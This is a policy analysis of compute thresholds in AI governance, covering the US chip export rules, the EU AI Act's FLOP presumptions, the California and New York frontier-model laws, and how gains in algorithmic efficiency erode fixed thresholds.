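In October 2022 the bureau added entry 3A090, for advanced chips, to its control list. The entry covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This interconnect bandwidth matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both conditions, with a speed score of 4,992 and a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second.

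Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but a bandwidth of only 400. It then made the H800, a similarly limited version of the H100, the A100's much faster successor. Neither needed a licence under the new entry. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software that reduced the delays from slower links.

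A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some unlisted chips could be nearly as good for training AI models as the listed ones. The bureau therefore dropped interconnect bandwidth from the definition, as the National Law Review (2023) reported. Slow links no longer exempted a fast chip, so the A800 and H800 were now listed. Officials also expected buyers to use larger numbers of smaller chips instead, so they added a limit on a chip's performance per square millimetre.

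### How to calculate TPP and performance density

The present definition uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

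MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and training consists mostly of these computations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each one as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.

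Anyone can calculate the A100's TPP from Nvidia's published specifications. The chip has 432 units for multiply-accumulate arithmetic, each of which performs 256 computations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, that gives about 156 trillion computations per second. The TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 826 square millimetres gives a performance density of 6.04.

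The entry has an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. The bureau applies less strict licensing rules to the lower tier. A chip belongs to a tier if it fits either of that tier's two rows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

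Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It uses the same die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Die area (mm²) | TPP | Performance density | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.04 | both in 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | both in 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | none |

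The H20 falls outside the lower tier. Its TPP is 2,368, and at its density the tier starts at 2,400. At its actual TPP, a density of 3.2 would also have put it in the tier, but its die is as large as the H100's, which keeps its density below that figure.

The density limit stops a designer from avoiding the controls by cutting a fast chip into pieces, unless each piece has a TPP below 1,600. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit, but its density would still be 19.4, which would keep it in the upper tier. A tenth would have a TPP of 1,582, so no density limit would apply. A buyer could legally assemble the equivalent of an H100 from ten of these small chips, but would have to connect ten times as many parts. Making a large chip less dense is expensive. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to stay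 off the list, roughly three and a half times the largest die that standard chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure.

Companies told the bureau that there were several ways to count operations under the 2022 rule, and it agreed that its notes did not ensure a consistent reading. The new notes settle points that could change the result considerably. For example, Nvidia's brochure for the H100 advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which would give a TPP of about 31,700. But that figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers in certain calculations because they are zero. The new notes require the figure without skipping, which halves the TPP.

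One part of the definition depends on the seller's intention rather than on measurement, much as the ozone treaty's treatment of a container depends on its purpose. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This exemption is mainly for gaming chips, but faster ones remain on the list. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

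### Memory bandwidth and the H200

TPP does not measure how quickly a chip reads from its memory, which matters most when people use a finished model. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip typically has to read the model's weights from memory, and when it serves few users at once, it spends most of its time on this reading. The H20 reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the original H100 at 3,350. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. The H20 can therefore be the faster chip for this task, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

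In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to any chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth. It did so by letter, without changing the limits in 3A090. In July it said it would grant the licences.

Memory bandwidth became part of a published rule in January 2026, when the bureau relaxed its policy on sales to China. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for any chip as powerful as the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. According to the Federal Register (2026), they now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's two examples are the H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, and the MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD, with about 20,900 and 6,000. The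 MI325X is just under both limits. As with the Itanium server in 2002, officials seem to have set the limits to fit products already on sale.

The H200 is still a listed chip, and an exporter has to meet many conditions. One is that sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its US sales, measured in total TPP. Every H200 has the same TPP, so for that product the condition limits the number of chips. If US customers have bought 100,000, the exporter can send at most 50,000 to China.

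Every shipment must also go through an independent laboratory in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires the laboratory to have no financial stake in the sale and to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory may choose a representative sample to test. Among AI rules, this is the closest equivalent yet to chemically analyzing the contents of a suspect gas cylinder.

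The chips reached China slowly. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August 2026, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping such chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The H200's TPP stayed the same throughout, while its legal treatment depended on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

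### Remote use and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not import a listed chip could still rent one abroad. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein traces this to January 2009, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an official opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The bureau reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. A Malaysian data centre that had lawfully bought a thousand H100s could therefore let engineers in Shenzhen train a model on them without any listed item crossing the Chinese border.

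An interim final rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that listed chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts shipments to US-owned companies there under certain conditions. It rescinded an earlier control on model weights and, following an executive order, uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

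Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,824 each. This conversion is consistent with a White House estimate in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, which equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s came to about 32 million TPP, well over the threshold. Even at full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. The threshold therefore prevents a company from renting enough capacity in one place to compete at the frontier, but leaves it enough to fine-tune models or run them for many customers.

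The difficulty in adding up TPP is deciding which chips to include. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites. The rule therefore counts data centres together if they operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data over a network. Some draft AI treaties face the same difficulty when they limit the size of a cluster. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider submitting comments to the bureau on the threshold and how TPP is added up. TPP measures speed, so the total does not reflect how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 700 H100s for a year gets nearly six times as much computation as one with 1,500 for a month.

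The bureau had to define a prohibited use as well as the object, because adjusting the limits in 3A090 would not have solved the problem. The chips in Malaysia were already on the list, and a lower limit would only have added slower ones. The user had changed, and officials cannot tell from a chip's properties who is using it or for what. The definition of prohibited use also applies if the use changes after delivery. A data centre that starts out serving local hospitals needs a licence if it later rents above-threshold capacity to a Chinese company, even though the chips have not moved.

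The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user, because officials do not consider them the same security threat. Like the ozone treaty's feedstock exemption, this one depends on what the owner does with the item. But a factory uses up its feedstock, while a chip that ranks videos can be used to train a model later the same day. Checking the exemption therefore requires records of customers and workloads rather than a laboratory test of the chip.

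### Chips on the four tests

A chip's identity is fixed. An A100 has the same circuits whoever owns it, and the owner cannot turn it into an H100 by further training. Because chips are physical, a government can also get them back, whereas returning a copied file would achieve nothing. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that in 1997 a distributor sold an American computer to a weapons research institute in Changsha, China, without a licence, and that it was back in the United States by the end of the year. The main difference from chemistry is that a chip's listed property is a matter of degree. Nvidia could stay under a TPP limit of 2,400 by making a chip with a TPP of 2,368, but a manufacturer cannot adjust CFC-11 in this way, because a molecule either is CFC-11 or is not.

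Measurability is nearly as good, at least for a finished chip. Two engineers with the same specifications should calculate the same TPP, and a laboratory can check the specifications against the chip. Measurement is harder at the factory, because a contract manufacturer makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know how fast they will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this in 2025 by presuming that any advanced logic chip belonged in the upper tier. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with a statement from an approved designer, or by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion). The manufacturer may estimate the count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. Transistor count is thus a proxy for TPP, itself a proxy for what the chip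 can do. The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to rebut for designers in some countries.

The link to harm is weaker. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that an earlier version of the controls covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The association represents chip sellers, but its description is accurate for the definition in 3A090. One H100 in a university laboratory is a listed item, although nobody could train a frontier model on it in a reasonable time. The H20 was unlisted in any quantity, even though ten thousand of them would make a powerful system for running models.

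Supporters of hardware controls can answer that the controls can work even if a chip's peak speed doesn't show what it is used for. Training a frontier model takes thousands of fast chips, so a government that controls where they go can limit who can train one. This is a good argument for listing chips, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists precursors, many of which also have peaceful uses. The argument holds only as long as developers cannot get the same result with slower or fewer chips.

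The other weakness is stability. The formula gives an A100 the same TPP every year, and the main limit of 4,800 has not changed since 2022. But Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, seven times the A100's, and officials have repeatedly changed which other properties they consider. They started with interconnect bandwidth, replaced it with density, and later added memory bandwidth to decide which listed chips could go to China.

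Whether the limit should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the United States wants to keep a lead over China, it can raise the limit as its own chips improve, as it did with MTOPS. If it wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, it has no reason to raise the limit when faster chips go on sale, and may have to lower it as developers learn to do more with the same hardware.

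## The EU AI Act and US state laws: category and training compute

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to models rather than chips. The models it regulates most heavily are those in the category "general-purpose AI model" that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model in this category poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. California and New York have since passed laws with a similar structure and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

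### The category

Article 3(63) of the Act describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that this wording gives developers no specific criteria and that a precise list of tasks would not be feasible. The Commission will therefore normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

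Language includes speech and computer code. The Commission gives it special weight because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A chess program or a weather model falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP. A speech transcription model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP meets both parts of the criterion, since its output is text, but the Commission would still exclude it because it does one narrow job. An unusually versatile model is also general-purpose if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

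The figure of 10^23 comes from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, essentially the model's weights) trained on a large amount of data should count as general. The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

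It then published estimates for eight widely used models of roughly the right size. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and put it above the threshold. A threshold of one billion parameters would have included the first model and excluded the second.

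CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, considers such one-dimensional thresholds a significant shift in the Act's approach. The original proposal was technologically neutral and regulated AI systems according to their context. Lawmakers added separate rules for models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act's underlying test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call this presumption the most concrete of the Act's several routes to systemic-risk status. The developer of a model with that status must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

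A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Large training runs are planned in advance, so the duty can arise before training starts. In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how they arrived at it.

The developer can use the same notification to argue that the model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers a risky model risky even with good safeguards. The duties continue to apply while officials consider the argument. If officials accept it and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify them again.

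The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
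- the number of registered end users

The Act doesn't weight these criteria or set a minimum score, so a developer can't calculate from them whether its model qualifies. Officials can use them to include small models that fall below the compute threshold.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks and indicators, by delegated act. It adopts such an act alone, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. Like an adjustment under the ozone treaty, a delegated act needs no national ratification. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still gave the EU figure as 10^25 in a survey of existing thresholds in September 2026. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according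 to EUbusiness.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, or 4N. If the developer trains the model on D tokens, the total is approximately

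C = 6 × N × D.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula omits some of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) included such details in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, and put the total at 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

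The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieved about 40 per cent of that speed. This gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. By either method, the model's training compute is well above the EU threshold and well below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US state laws.

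Some models use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula should count only the active parameters, because the chips perform no operations with the others for that token. This gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, whereas counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

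The choice of method can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on when its training compute is close to it. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest requiring both methods and taking the geometric mean of the estimates, which for Llama would be 4.1 × 10^25. The European Commission lets developers choose any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25.

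This tolerance is much larger than a laboratory would need to identify CFC-11. It matters less when the neighbouring thresholds are a factor of ten away, since most models will not be close to the threshold. The developers most likely to be close are those who planned their training run with the threshold in mind.

### What counts as training

Even a perfect count of operations would not determine which ones belong to the model, and the guidelines set a different rule for each threshold. For the 10^23 criterion, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts, in principle, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release. The Act's preamble specifically mentions the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced.

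In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation towards training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of that particular model. Developers would not have to track minor operations in detail if these together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. This approach differs from the official one on several points.

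| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Count the compute that generated it, unless the data are public | Leave it out if other developers could reuse the data |
| Reinforcement learning | Count it under the general rule, but not the training of separate models that score the attempts | Count it, including attempts that depend on the model's current state |
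| Experiments and discarded runs | Leave out if they contribute only lessons for the staff | Leave out |
| Merged models | Add the compute behind all the combined weights | Count a shared base once and add the separate training; for a mixture built from existing models, count only the largest |
| Distillation | Leave out the training of the parent model | Leave out the parent's training, but count its work if it produces signals specific to the new model |

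Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 3 × 10^24 on generating private training text, of which it keeps the best tenth. The guidelines count all the generated text, including what was rejected, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. The alternative proposal counts only the 8 × 10^24, so the developer would not have to notify. If the developer publishes the text, the total under the guidelines also falls below the official threshold, although the model is the same. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable data partly because nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it or how many attempts were discarded. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble.

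In reinforcement learning, the measured training compute can depend heavily on which steps are counted. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The study estimates that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Go programs are not general-purpose models, but developers of language models now use reinforcement learning heavily, and DeepSeek used an estimated 20 per cent of its R1 model's compute for post-training.

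How merged models are counted can change a training compute total tenfold. If a developer combines ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture, the guidelines point to a total of 10^26, while Erben and colleagues would record 10^25. They reason that the mixture mostly draws on abilities the component models already had. They admit that a developer could exploit their rule by hiding compute in the component models, in which case regulators might have to add up the compute of every component.

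Because experiments don't count toward the threshold, a company could spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP finding a more efficient training method, then train its product with 9 × 10^24 and stay under the limit. Counting the experiments would be hard to justify, since their results may benefit every later model the company makes. But without them, the reported figure covers only one training run and is a poor measure of the effort behind the model.

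### When a modified model becomes a new one

The European Commission treats a model as beginning when its main training run starts. Any later changes by the same developer count as part of the same model, so a new version is not a new legal item.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the Llama figure. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations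 would have made it a distinct model.

These rules are clear, but the compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B to give answers that people prefer. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of this work took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the compute needed to create a new model under the one-third rule. That stage improved the average test score only slightly. But in 2023, other researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with a budget of less than $200. The result is still the old model under the one-third rule, although an inspector concerned about misuse would regard it as a different item.

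The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous modifications, but also thousands of companies that adapt models for customer service or translation.

### California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani and colleagues told him that thresholds are imperfect but often necessary, and that policymakers should be able to change the metric a threshold uses as well as its number. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

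SB 53 also starts with a category. A "foundation model" is one that its developer has trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both types prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by changing the number format. The total covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and another 10^25 to generate the training text could argue that its model is under the limit.

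The law applies only to developers who train frontier models, and their duties depend on their revenue. All of them must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information when they release a frontier model. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if its annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

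Revenue is easy to check because accountants already audit it. But it is a less reliable sign of who can build a dangerous model, since a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Such a company could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and still be exempt from the heavier duties.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. This clause addressed a gap, because a distilled model can acquire much of its parent's ability without the parent's compute counting toward its own total.

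Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government opposes both states' laws. The same month Hochul signed the act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

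California's threshold is slower to change than the EU's. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Erben and colleagues want the EU to review its threshold much more often, either twice a year or through continuous assessment by an expert body. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and aiming it at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that officials have time to examine each model properly. They also considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. Such a threshold would update automatically, but developers could not plan around it, and a leading company could move everyone's threshold by choosing what to disclose.

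### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose going further than the revenue tests. They argue that frontier AI rules should apply to the large companies that develop the technology, regardless of the properties of particular models. They suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger, and mention a figure of around $1 billion.

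They point out that many risks arise from what a company does across all its models, such as protecting its weights badly, using an unreleased system to automate its own research, or ignoring warnings from its staff. A rule attached to one model deals with such conduct only indirectly, and it gives the company a reason to design its next model to fall just outside the rule. A company-wide rule would also avoid most disputes about merged models and synthetic data, because it would not matter which model the compute belonged to.

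The proposal is persuasive for domestic supervision, and banking regulators already work this way, but it is less useful for a control list. A company has a clear legal identity and audited accounts, but if it publishes a model's weights, its duties do not bind the people who download them. Customs officials or treaty parties would still need to know which files to control. The rules would also have to define spending on AI research, and companies could disagree about whether a chip purchase or an engineer's salary counts.

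### Compute as a first filter

Compute remains in use despite these difficulties mainly because developers can estimate it before training, whereas test results come only afterwards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but warns that someone may steal or misuse a model before anyone has measured its capabilities. A compute threshold lets the government ask for tests and security in advance.

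A compute threshold is also a single number, and a high one is expensive to reach. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. Most university groups and small companies never spend that much on one model, so they know without testing anything that the rule doesn't apply to them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer examination. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, and the model can then be cleared. The argument would be much weaker for a ban, because it would prohibit every harmless model it covered.

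The filter depends on a link between compute and ability that the evidence supports only on average. Language models' errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as compute increases, but particular skills are less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose sharply. In another experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more compute. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can guess its general level of ability, but not whether it has the particular skill an attack requires.

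The figures also come from the developers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking them. An official can compare the estimate based on the model's design with the one based on hardware, but the developer supplies the inputs for both. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest further measures, including checking electricity use, protecting whistleblowers, and looking more closely at any model that performs surprisingly well for its reported compute. Cloud companies' billing records would be stronger evidence, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their machines.

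With a compute threshold, the developer's own report determines whether a model is on the list. Governments also report their own figures under the ozone treaty, but those figures only show whether a country is within its limit.

Even with honestly reported figures, a compute threshold would miss specialised models that are dangerous at low compute. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported changing the settings of a program for designing medicines so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that the program predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of these molecules, and making one is a separate task from designing it. The program was tiny compared with language models and had only one use, so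 it would fail both steps of the EU definition.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a second threshold for specialised models. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, above 10^23. The lower threshold would have covered ESM3, a 2024 protein model trained with about 10^24 operations. It would not have covered the program that generated the structure of VX, because its developers trained it on small molecules and used far less compute.

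## How efficiency gains change what a compute threshold catches

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, because researchers keep finding better model designs, training procedures and training data. This trend is usually described as a rise in algorithmic efficiency. As efficiency rises, models on both sides of a fixed legal threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, become more capable.

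### The arithmetic of erosion

If methods improve by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take

C ÷ g^t

operations after t years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Two years later, training a model with the same ability takes 10^25 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at the slow rate, and 10^25 ÷ 60², or about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, at the fast rate. If a developer runs its chips at 40 per cent of peak speed, as Meta did, the original training run would take a thousand H100s nearly ten months. After two years of slow progress, the same thousand chips would need about a month. If progress were fast, a single H100 would need less than three months.

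The ozone treaty did not face this problem, because a better factory can make CFC-12 more cheaply but cannot make a kilogram of it destroy more ozone. A quota of 100 tonnes therefore allows the same amount of damage every year. If better manufacturing had tripled the damage per kilogram each year, 100 tonnes would have destroyed as much ozone after two years as 900 tonnes did at the start, and governments would have had to cut the quota by eight-ninths to keep the damage constant.

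### How researchers estimate the rate

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next token in standard collections of text. The analysis starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

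L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The error falls as N or D grows. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text, in amounts that compound every year, and estimated the yearly growth that best fit the results. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

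This estimate covers only the main training run and cannot separate better algorithms from better data. Projected over nine years, it implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues found no gain that large in their dataset. They warn that their work is not good evidence that a very small model can be made to match a very large one.

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looked at newer models, from 2023 to 2025, and included some of the gains from post-training. For each score level on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before. Across these lines, the median fall in required compute was 16-fold a year. The weighted average, using weights he chose himself, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

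One line fell about 2-fold a year and another about 30,000-fold, and some rest on only two or three models. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, so the top of Barnett's range is well above what Scher believes. A critic in the comments objected that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and that some use more compute to answer each question, but still expected the training compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

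*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold once their error margins are included. The gains are hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of use before they can show a long trend. Comparing models from different companies can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were treated as one month of progress, the yearly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

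The 2024 statistical method assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute have better or worse techniques than the rest, the estimate is biased, and true progress could be as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's review. The review's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

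| Estimate | Yearly factor | FLOP needed after two years for an ability that took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
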